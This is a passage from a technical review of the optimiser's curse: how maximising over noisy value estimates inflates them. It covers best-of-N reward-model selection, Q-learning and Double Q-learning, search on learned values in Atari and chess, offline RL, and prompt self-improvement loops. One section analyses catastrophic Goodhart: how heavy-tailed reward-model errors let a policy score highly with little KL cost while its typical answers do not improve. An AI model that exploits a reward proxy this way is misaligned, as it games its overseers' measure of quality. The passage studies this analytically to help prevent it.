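The approximation is too high throughout the table. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) subtract $(\ln \ln n + \ln 4\pi)/(2\sqrt{2 \ln n})$ from it, which lowers the figure for 100 options from 3.03 to 2.37. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options but in direct proportion to $\sigma$, so halving the errors reduces it more than cutting the number of options from 100 to 10.

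### Overrating an option and choosing badly

An agent that picks among three equally good options overrates its choice by $0.85\sigma$ but loses nothing, since any other choice would have been worth the same. If the true values differ, the agent can also choose the wrong option. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives simulated results for three options whose true values lie some distance apart:

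| Distance between true values, in units of σ | Average overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A simulation error made the original overestimates much too small (0.22 instead of 0.54 at a distance of 1). *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the overestimate from regret (the value lost by not choosing the best option) and shows that the right correction depends on which one the decision-maker wants to reduce.

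If the errors are independent draws from the same distribution, choosing the option with the highest estimate is never worse on average than choosing at random. Suppose option A is worth at least as much as option B. Any set of errors that gives B the highest estimate has an equally likely counterpart in which the errors of A and B are swapped. In that counterpart A has the highest estimate, because it has B's error and a true value at least as high. A is therefore chosen at least as often as B. This holds for every pair, so the agent chooses better options at least as often as worse ones, and the average true value of its choices is at least the plain average across all options.

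### When some estimates are noisier than others

The swapping argument fails if the errors have different spreads. Suppose an agent knows that one action is worth 1. Nine other actions are worth 0, but the agent only has estimates of their values, with independent normal errors whose standard deviation is 1. Each of these estimates is below 1 with probability 0.841, so all nine are with probability $0.841^9 \approx 0.21$. Argmax therefore picks an action worth 0 about 79% of the time. The highest estimate averages about 1.55, while the actual return averages 0.21.

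That is still better than choosing at random, which yields 0.1 on average. But if the standard deviation is 2, argmax finds the good action only 3.6% of the time, and a random choice would do nearly three times as well. The good action's estimate is always exactly 1, so errors never raise it.

A network usually estimates the values of familiar actions more accurately than those of unfamiliar ones. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) uses a model with this difference in accuracy to explain why tree search with a value function trained on Atari games can lower an agent's score.

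Yano and colleagues work out what happens as the number of options grows. In their setting, a language model writes $n$ answers to a problem that has a checkable solution, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and that wrong answers have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The highest score among the correct answers is roughly $\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, and the highest among the wrong ones is roughly $\mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. If wrong answers have a lower mean but a wider spread, correct answers tend to win when $n$ is small and wrong ones when $n$ is large. As $n$ grows further, the chance of selecting a correct answer falls towards zero. The two maxima are about equal at

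$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

$n^\star$ is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the means are 1 apart and $\sigma_c$ is 1, lowering $\sigma_w$ from 1.3 to 1.2 raises $n^\star$ from about 260 to about 270,000. Yano and colleagues also used several reward models to score 10,000 answers per problem on a large set of maths and coding problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out.

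### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate before choosing, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Suppose the true values come from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the prior, and the estimate for option $i$ has a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The expected true value, given the estimate, is then

$$\hat\mu_i = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma_i^2}\,(v_i - m)$$

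The fraction is the share of the variation in such estimates that comes from real differences in value. The noisier an estimate is, the further the formula moves it towards the mean.

An agent that chooses the option with the highest $\hat\mu_i$ is not disappointed on average, because each $\hat\mu_i$ is by definition the average true value of option $i$ given everything the agent has observed. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that this agent chooses at least as well on average as one that uses the raw estimates. If all the errors have the same spread, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged and only corrects the agent's expectations. If the spreads differ, shrinkage can also change which option the agent chooses.

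Both guarantees depend on the prior. In the example with one known action and nine worthless ones, suppose the agent uses a prior with mean 0 for the nine:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Each estimate is multiplied by | Estimate needed to beat the known action | Chance of choosing a worthless action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | about 3 in a million |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 72% |

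Shrinking estimates towards a prior mean does little to protect an agent that overestimates how much the values of unfamiliar actions vary. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that this is the usual mistake, because people who know little about the options tend to use priors wider than the true distribution. Smith and Winkler partly address this with a hierarchical prior, which uses the estimates of all the options to help work out the mean they should shrink towards.

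Another remedy, which needs no prior, is for the agent to make two independent, unbiased estimates of each option, then use one set to choose and the other to value the chosen option. The second estimate's error didn't influence the choice, so it still averages zero. This removes the bias from the chosen option's estimated value but doesn't improve the choice itself, and dividing the data between two estimates makes each of them noisier.

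### Overestimates that feed back into training

Q-learning uses the maximum in its training targets as well as in its choices, so overestimates can build up. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this for a state with $n$ equally good actions, whose estimates have independent errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The errors average zero, but the highest estimate is too high by an average of

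$$c = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, $c$ is 0.067. The next target includes this overestimate, and taking the maximum again adds another. If every state had the same bias and the errors never faded, the total overestimate would settle at $b = \gamma c/(1-\gamma)$, the solution of $b = \gamma(b + c)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95, that is 19 times $c$, or about 1.27.

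A uniform overestimate would be harmless, but the overestimate varies between states, and discounting can make the true differences in value between neighbouring states tiny. If the only reward is 1 at a goal 60 steps away and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the first step towards the goal raises the value of the agent's position by only about 0.002, far less than an error of 0.067. Thrun and Schwartz calculate that with five actions and a 60-step path, Q-learning should be expected to fail unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0094, whatever the discount factor.

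This was tested on a simulated robot with five possible movements, which earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for hitting an obstacle. Even the best of the function approximators failed completely with a discount factor of 0.98. In one of the neural network versions, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

**Double Q-learning.** Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, applied the two-estimate remedy to these targets. The agent keeps two tables of values, A and B, and updates one of them after each step. When it updates A, it uses A to find the best next action but takes that action's value from B:

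$$r + \gamma\, Q^B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s',a')\big)$$

It swaps their roles to update B. The two tables learn from different experiences, so a chance overestimate in one usually isn't repeated in the other. But the targets can be too low, because B gives an unbiased estimate for an action that may not be the best one.

Van Hasselt compared Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or stop playing, which paid $0. After 100,000 rounds, each of which updated every action, Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet at more than $22. A learning rate that shrank more slowly reduced these values to about $9.60. With so many bets, some had usually done better than average by luck, and taking the maximum carried their inflated values into the targets for all the others. Double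 Q-learning approached the true values much faster. In a small grid world with random rewards, it also earned much more than Q-learning, although its value for the starting state was hardly more accurate.

These experiments used tables and random rewards, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that overestimation can occur without either. Suppose a state has $m$ equally good actions, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but have a mean square of $C > 0$. The highest estimate is then too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, whatever caused the errors. With four actions and a mean squared error of 1, for example, it is too high by at least 0.577.

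They also found that the deep Q-network (DQN) overestimated its values in all 49 Atari games tested, by varying amounts. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, the target network, to make training more stable. Double DQN uses the current network to choose the next action and the target network to value it. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell just as its estimates rose sharply, while Double DQN learned much more steadily. Double DQN raised the median score across the games from 93.5 to 114.7, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester. When games began from positions taken from human play, it raised the median from 47.5 to 88.4.

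Double DQN changed only the target and used settings tuned for the original DQN, so its higher scores are good evidence that overestimation had been lowering DQN's scores. But DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its values, and Double DQN did worse on some games, such as Centipede. Overestimation is still pervasive in reinforcement learning, according to *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025).

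**The minimum of two critics.** For actor-critic methods such as DDPG, Fujimoto and colleagues found that the Double DQN correction helped little. The actor changes slowly, so the current and target networks give almost the same estimates and share most of their errors. Training two actors with two critics, as in double Q-learning, reduced the overestimation but didn't remove it. TD3's minimum of two critics goes further. The table shows average returns on four simulated movement tasks, with and without it:

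| Task | Full TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

Taking the minimum made a large difference on three tasks and almost none on HalfCheetah. It can help so much partly because it penalises uncertainty. The lower of two independent normal estimates is on average $0.56\sigma$ below the true value, so taking the minimum lowers the estimates of noisy options more than those of well-known ones. In the example with nine worthless actions, choosing by the lower of two independent estimates reduces the chance of picking a worthless one from 79% to 21%, while averaging the two reduces it only to 52%. TD3's two critics learn from the same data and targets, so their errors are correlated and the minimum protects less than in this calculation.

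### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

When errors are independent and normal with equal spread, an option with a higher score always has a higher expected true value. By the shrinkage formula, an option whose score is $u$ above the mean has an expected true value $\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}u$ above the mean. The rest of $u$ is expected error.

That no longer holds when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution and errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. An error exceeds 10 about once in a thousand draws, while a true value exceeds even 5 only about once in 3.5 million. An option with an estimate of 10 therefore almost certainly has a large error, and its true value is probably ordinary.

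Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider a score $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an independent error, and select the options with $U$ above some threshold. If the error has sufficiently light tails and $V$ has no upper limit, the average $V$ of the selected options rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has heavy tails and $V$ has sufficiently lighter ones, the average $V$ returns to what it was without selection. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This result is consistent with the swapping argument, under which selection can become useless but not worse than a random choice.

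The benefit of adding options disappears sooner when the errors have heavier tails. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated choices among up to 512 options. With normal errors, the chosen option kept improving as the number of options grew. With t-distributed errors of up to six degrees of freedom, it improved at first and then got worse. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still improving at 512 options, although the theory predicts an eventual decline here too.

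Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in language model training, a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model. Suppose a new policy behaves like the base model except that, with probability $1/t$, it gives an answer scoring about $t$. This raises the average score by about 1. If the base model produces such answers with probability $q$, the KL divergence is roughly

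$$\frac{1}{t}\left(\ln\frac{1/t}{q} - 1\right)$$

With a heavy tail, where $q = t^{-3}$, the KL divergence is about 0.013 when $t$ is 1,000, and it goes to zero as $t$ grows. With an exponential tail, where $q = e^{-t}$, it is about 0.99 at the same $t$ and stays close to 1 as $t$ grows. Under heavy tails, a policy can therefore get a high average score from very rare answers with almost no KL divergence, while its typical answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but they don't claim that training would usually find them.

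Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 answers sampled from a language model, the scores of the reward model Starling 7B were approximately normal. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings that would exploit the same model, but found only modest scores, on text that the language model would almost never write. This suggests that the errors had light tails too. But the favourable theorems also require the errors to be independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

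### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

The optimiser's curse now affects systems that improve themselves by trial and error. In one common design, a language model proposes changes to its own instructions, tests each version on a small set of tasks and keeps the best if it beats the current one. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied such loops with Qwen models that wrote four new versions per round, and measured real progress on 600 separate tasks.

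If the true effects of the proposed changes have standard deviation $s$ and the measurement errors have standard deviation $e$, the best-scoring of $K$ proposals is overrated by an average of

$$\frac{e^2}{s^2+e^2}\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\;\kappa_K$$

Here $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four proposals and 1.77 for sixteen. The first fraction is the part of each measured difference that shrinkage would remove. If, for example, $s$ is 3 percentage points and $e$ is 8, a plausible error for 16 test tasks, the highest-scoring of four proposals looks 7.7 points better than it is. With 256 tasks, $e$ falls to 2 and the overestimate to 1.1 points. The formula assumes fresh test tasks in each round and doesn't account for the rule that a proposal must beat the current version.

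Most loops reuse the same tasks. In a preregistered experiment that did so with 16 tasks, the final version's score on the tasks used for selection was 13 to 20 points above its real accuracy. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A loop could still make real progress while overstating it. On TREC, a question-classification benchmark, the smaller model gained 13.7 points with 16 tasks and 24.2 with 256. On Banking77, a benchmark for sorting bank customers' queries, the reported gain for loops with 16 tasks was 12.5 points, but their real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

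Hu and Tang found similar gaps in GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts. With 16 validation tasks, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, where the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77, where the real gain was about 1. When it started from its own best earlier result, it reported another 25 points on each benchmark, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

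In Q-learning, bootstrapping from an inflated value raises the next target. Reusing tasks in these loops has a different effect, because the current version's inflated score makes it harder for the next proposal to win. Later changes were less overrated than the formula predicts. Hu and Tang suggest that the inflated score may also keep a lucky version in place when a better one is proposed, though their experiments don't settle this.

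Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't reliably help. One that used Bayesian shrinkage, with a prior estimated from an earlier run, finished about 2 points below the simple rule on average, though that difference could be chance. It did significantly worse on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the prior came from a single run. For reporting progress, it worked better to test the first and latest versions on 64 tasks kept out of selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and took about a tenth as much testing as the loop otherwise did with 16 tasks. A single result was still typically off by about 6 points, so confirming a gain of only a few points would take several hundred tasks.

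## When does searching over a trained value function hurt, and when does it help?

Search should help an agent that has an accurate model of its environment, because the agent counts real rewards that a greedy agent can only estimate. Search can also hurt, because it maximises over many more value estimates than the greedy rule does, many of them for states the agent rarely met in training. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how the agent learned its values.

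### Exact look-ahead on trained Atari agents

Hallak and colleagues added a search to Rainbow, a strong descendant of the deep Q-network. They used publicly available agents that had trained on 50 million frames and played at a superhuman level. They changed only how the agents chose actions. Before each move, the program tried every sequence of $d$ actions in an Atari emulator, added up the discounted rewards, and added the agent's value estimate for the final state. It then took the first action of the sequence with the highest total. The emulator supplied the exact next states and rewards, so a faulty model of the game can't explain the results.

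Scores often fell, sometimes to the level of random play. They fell most at depth 1, and Frostbite was the worst-affected game.

One position from Breakout, in which the player moves a bat to keep a ball in play, shows what went wrong. The ball is dropping and the agent should move left. Rainbow's values for the current state rank "left" first. A one-step search instead compares the values of the four possible next states. The state after "left" has the lowest value, so the search moves right. During training, the agent had mostly moved left in such positions, so the network had plenty of training on the state after "left" and correctly gave it a low value, since the agent was about to lose. The network had very little training on the other three states and gave them values closer to the average, which were too high.

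A greedy agent never makes this comparison, since all four of its numbers belong to one familiar state.

To support the example, Hallak and colleagues measured the Bellman error, the gap between a value estimate and the target computed one step later. It was 1.5 times as large for the other actions as for Rainbow's own choice in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite. They also found that Rainbow and the one-step search chose the same action in only 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. Random choices would have agreed with Rainbow more often, 25% of the time with Breakout's four actions and 5.6% with Frostbite's 18. The search therefore tended to avoid the action Rainbow had learned to take, rather than just adding noise to its choices.

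### Unequal noise, and a correction for it

The explanation resembles the earlier example of one action with a known value and nine with noisy estimates. Hallak and colleagues assume that value estimates at leaves reached through Rainbow's own choice of first action have normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma_o$, while those reached through any other first action have errors with a larger standard deviation $\sigma_e$. With $A$ actions and a search of depth $d$, $A^{d-1}$ leaves have the smaller standard deviation and $A^d - A^{d-1}$ have the larger one. They also assume the worst case, in which the rewards along the way don't help to tell good actions from bad ones.

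At depth 1, Rainbow's choice has a single leaf, whose estimated value is right on average, while the highest estimate among the other leaves is too high. If $\sigma_e/\sigma_o$ equals the measured ratio of Bellman errors, the overestimate is about $1.3\sigma_o$ in Breakout and $3.6\sigma_o$ in Frostbite. If all actions are also equally good, Rainbow's choice would score highest about 20% of the time in Breakout and 0.5% in Frostbite, which is not far from the 18% and 1.96% measured in the experiment.

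That is a decent fit for such a simple model, but it doesn't show that noise was the whole problem. In the model, every estimate is right on average, but in the Breakout position the values of the unfamiliar states were too high as a group. Both kinds of error push the search towards unfamiliar actions, and the agreement figures don't show how much each contributed.

The proposed remedy handicaps every first action except Rainbow's own. From the value of each such action, the search subtracts $\gamma^d(B_e - B_o)$, where $B_e$ and $B_o$ are the expected overestimates for the two groups of leaves. For all but the smallest trees,

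$$B_e - B_o \approx \sqrt{2 \ln A}\left(\sigma_e\sqrt{d} - \sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\right) - \frac{\sigma_e - \sigma_o}{2}$$

The program estimates the two standard deviations from the Bellman errors at the root of the tree, so the correction needs no further training. Under the model's assumptions, the corrected search on average favours Rainbow's choice exactly when that choice is better.

With this correction, scores rose steadily with search depth. At depth 4 they were often more than double Rainbow's, and in BeamRider they were about five times as high. In Asteroids, however, the uncorrected search did just as well.

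Hallak and colleagues multiplied the correction by a constant that they tuned. The tuning probably makes the method look safer than it would be in a new setting, because a large enough constant stops the search from ever choosing a different action from Rainbow's. It can't explain the gains, though, because the search could outscore Rainbow only by choosing different actions that turned out better. The trained values were therefore good enough to search with, provided that the search chose an unfamiliar action only when its estimated value was clearly higher.

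### Limiting the maximum to familiar actions

Offline reinforcement learning has a closely related problem. The Atari search asked for values in unfamiliar states, while offline training asks for the values of unfamiliar actions in recorded states. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and trace them to three sources:

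- The data may contain nothing similar to the action.
- It may contain too few examples of a chancy action to show the average outcome.
- Training gives the most weight to whatever is common in the data, so the network may fit rare actions badly even when there are enough examples of them.

In one of their experiments, DDPG trained on a million steps recorded from an expert controlling a simulated hopping robot. The agent soon began to choose actions that the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. An expert's record contains few bad actions, so it gives the critic little evidence that they are bad.

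Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) restricts which actions the agent can choose from. A generative model learns to imitate the actions in the data and proposes $n$ actions for the current state. A second network may adjust each proposal by at most $\Phi$, and the agent takes the one the critic rates highest. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, BCQ is plain imitation. As $n$ grows and $\Phi$ comes to span the whole range of actions, it approaches Q-learning. On every task, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data. When the data came from an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time and noisily the rest, BCQ did much better than that expert. Plain imitation beat BCQ only on clean expert data.

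Fujimoto and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the version that stores values in a table. If the environment is deterministic and the data consists of complete runs, then from any recorded state, Q-learning restricted to recorded actions does at least as well as the policy that collected the data. Determinism matters because, in the example with three recorded runs, the restriction would have allowed every move on the path to $s_3$, so a fluke reward of 10 would still have misled the agent.

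The same approach works on Atari. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared several methods on fixed data from a single policy. The existing algorithms did worse than both an online DQN and the policy that produced the data. A version of BCQ for discrete actions did best, and the strongest algorithms also had the most stable value estimates.

**Setting how hard to maximise.** Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, simplify BCQ by removing the adjustment network. The agent draws $N$ actions from a model $\mu$ of the data and takes the one with the highest value. It uses the same rule in its training targets:

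$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \{a'_1, \dots, a'_N\}} Q(s', a'), \qquad a'_i \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s')$$

With $N = 1$, the agent learns the value of the policy that produced the data. As $N$ grows, the method approaches Q-learning over all the actions that $\mu$ could propose. A larger $N$ never makes the policy worse if the values are exact, but it can with a learned critic, because more draws are more likely to include an action that the critic overrates.

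Suppose that $\mu$ proposes a good action 5% of the time and a bad, badly overrated one 0.1% of the time. The table shows how likely each is to be among the $N$ candidates:

| N | Good action among the candidates | Overrated action among the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 72% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |
| 400 | nearly 100% | 33% |

Up to about 100 draws, the agent mostly gains chances to find the good action. Beyond that, it mostly gains chances to be fooled.

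The experiments used values of $N$ from 5 to 400 on simulated movement tasks. On some datasets, returns kept improving as $N$ rose. On datasets that mixed data from a half-trained policy and a fully trained one, returns tended to fall, and on a few they were erratic. A little maximisation was often enough, and with $N = 5$ EMaQ usually matched or beat earlier methods. On one running task, taking the best of five random actions raised a policy's return from about 0 to about 2,000. Other tasks needed more draws, with the best $N$ ranging from 8 to 128, and on the larger mazes no value of $N$ worked.

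The quality of $\mu$ also mattered. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried two kinds of generative model that performed almost identically when used only to imitate the data. With one of them, EMaQ did much worse and never improved steadily as $N$ increased. A model can be good enough for imitation and still occasionally propose odd actions, which a maximising agent can then pick out.

**Lowering or avoiding unfamiliar values.** Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available but changes the critic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training loss, which in its most common form is

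$$\alpha\left(\ln \sum_a \exp Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

In the earlier state, actions A, B and C had values of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5. If the data contains only B, the penalty pushes A down with strength $0.49\alpha$ and C down with strength $0.11\alpha$, and pushes B up with strength $0.60\alpha$. The strongest downward push is on A, the unrecorded action that the greedy rule would have chosen. With a large enough $\alpha$, the critic's average value for the agent's policy is, with high probability, no higher than the true one, although the values of individual actions can still be too high.

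Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates an unrecorded action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a state value on recorded actions with a squared error that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. In the three-run example, the data contains two moves from $s_2$, worth 10 and 0. Equal weights give $s_2$ a value of 5, the average. If underestimates count nine times as much, the value is 9, close to the maximum of 10. The agent then prefers the path through $s_2$, which joins two runs. IQL then trains its policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those whose estimated value is higher than the state value.

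### Coverage: when the critic has seen the alternatives

A plain argmax can work very well in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million games played on the website Lichess. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15.3 billion labelled moves. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict the labels. The program plays by running the network on each legal move and choosing the move with the highest prediction, without searching.

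The largest version reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Ratings are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect about 76% of the available points. Against other programs, the same version reached only 2299, compared with 2713 for the Stockfish setup that had labelled its data. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such programs, pointing out that online ratings run well above those from in-person tournaments and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games. Strong players who studied the games found that most losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder. A player that chooses by argmax and sometimes badly overrates a move would lose this way, though the analysis doesn't establish the cause.

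The study also compared three things a network could learn to predict. One network predicted the value of each legal move. Another predicted the value of a position, and the program chose moves by using it to evaluate the position after every legal move. The third learned to copy Stockfish's best move, which is known as behavioural cloning. The first comparison used the same games for all three, which favoured the network that predicted move values, because each position provides about 30 move values, one per legal move, but only one position value and one best move. A second comparison gave each network 40 million data points.

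| The network predicts | Puzzles solved, same games | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

With equal data, the two value networks were about equally strong, so the advantage of move values had come from having more labels. Cloning was still about 250 points behind. That gap can't all be credited to maximising over values, because a best-move label omits how good the move is and how close the others came. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that cloning would nearly catch up if it learned from Stockfish's full ranking of the moves, but they didn't test this.

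The position-value program uses the same method that hurt performance so much on Atari, an exact one-step look-ahead with a learned value at the end. Here the method worked, although many of the positions it had to evaluate follow moves that no player in the data had made. Unlike Rainbow, the program was trained on positions from a huge number of different games rather than mostly from one policy's play, and on labels from a strong outside engine rather than from the network's own later estimates.

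Another test changed only the training data's coverage of positions. By default, training drew evenly from all distinct positions. When it drew positions as often as they occur in real games, so that common openings dominated, the share of puzzles solved fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

The network was also limited in what it could evaluate. It accepts 1,968 encoded moves, of which about 30 are legal in a typical position, and it had learned values only for legal ones. When the argmax ran over all 1,968, it picked a legal move in 0.5% of ordinary test positions and in none of the positions from an encyclopedia of openings. The cloning network picked a legal move at least 99.5% of the time. In chess, the argmax can be restricted to legal moves because the rules identify them, but few other environments come with a list of the actions that a critic has learned to judge. A smaller version of the program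 also fell from 2054 to 1539 in a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions.

### Training on the search's own choices

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned values that it could search with. It had no outside engine to label positions, so it trained on data from its own search. Its network takes in a position $s$ and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an expected result, $v$. The search simulates many lines of play from the current position, favouring moves at each step with a high probability, a high average value so far and few visits. The program then chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.

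The program plays both sides of a game this way until it ends in a win, draw or loss, recorded as $z = 1$, 0 or −1. Training then reduces

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \ln \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ contains the search's visit frequencies. The first term fits the value to the result of the game, the second moves the policy towards the search's choices, and the third keeps the network's parameters small.

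If AlphaZero's network overrates some type of position, the search steers the program into it, the program loses games, and training on those losses lowers the value. This is the same corrective feedback as before, applied to the states that the search selects. Rainbow's values weren't corrected this way because search was added only after training. AlphaZero's targets are also final results rather than other estimates, so an error can't pass from one target to the next.

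The search scores a move by the average value of the leaves it has visited below that move, whereas the Atari search used the single highest leaf value. One badly overrated leaf therefore has less influence, though it can still attract more visits.

Ruoss and colleagues measured how much this kind of search adds by testing AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, in three forms. The first played the policy network's top move, the second looked one move ahead and chose the move with the best value, and the third ran a search of 400 simulations.

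| Program | Policy network only | One-step look-ahead with values | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

More maximisation helped at each stage, including the one-step look-ahead that had done the most harm on Atari. In Silver and colleagues' own tests, AlphaZero kept playing better as it was given more thinking time. It lost none of its 100 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined about 70 million.

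Atari agents can also benefit from training with a search. In a second set of experiments, Hallak and colleagues trained DQN agents from scratch, using the uncorrected search to choose every action. Each agent trained for two days on the same hardware. The table starts with published scores for ordinary DQN and Rainbow agents for comparison. These scores are from the point at which an agent without search would have finished two days of training, which is roughly 30 million frames in most games.

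| Game | DQN | Rainbow | Search, depth 1 | Search, depth 2 | Search, depth 3 | Search, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,664 | 1,594 | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 |
| Breakout | 377 | 327 | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,398 | 3,600 | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 |
| Space Invaders | 1,132 | 2,162 | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 |
| Video Pinball | 163,720 | 641,235 | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 |

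Depth 4 beat Rainbow in four of the five games, even though its slow search limited the agent to about a million frames. Scores no longer collapsed, but one step of look-ahead still did worse than plain DQN in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. The searching agents also looked ahead with the emulator, which DQN and Rainbow did not, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from better-trained values and how much from seeing real rewards in advance.

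A mismatch can also arise in the opposite direction, when a network learns from games played with search and then has to play without it. Miłosz and colleagues further trained a Leela network of this kind on games it played without search. It then solved 94.9% of a large set of puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. The mismatch seems to have weakened this network only slightly, or else two thousand training steps were too few to correct it.

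### Real outcomes within reach

A search depends less on its value function when it can reach states where no estimate is needed. Hallak and colleagues found that agents searching to a depth of 4 achieved the highest possible score in Boxing and Pong in the first round of training. The value function had learned very little by then, so the rewards found during the search must have been nearly enough to play these games perfectly.

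This probably also explains why deeper searches harmed the pre-trained Rainbow agents less than one-step searches did. The extra real rewards along the longer paths seem likely to matter more than discounting, which is the explanation Hallak and colleagues give. Discounting gives the estimates at the leaves less weight as the tree gets deeper, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the usual choice on Atari, four steps reduce that weight by only 4%.

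The chess transformer chooses moves without searching ahead to real outcomes, which can cause trouble in completely winning positions. Its predictions fall into 128 bins, and several moves can land in the top one, so the program can't distinguish a quick checkmate from a slow one. It sometimes switched between winning plans from move to move and ended up drawing or even losing. A search that reaches checkmate doesn't have to rely on such fine differences between estimates, and Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish's search to help their "searchless" player finish games it was already winning. When the network and Stockfish both gave the top five moves a winning chance above 99%, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest.

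### Critics that guide robot policies

Robots can rarely look ahead to a real outcome, so recent work relies on keeping the critic's inputs close to its training data. This work usually starts with a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers leave this policy unchanged and use a critic to improve its choices as the robot acts.

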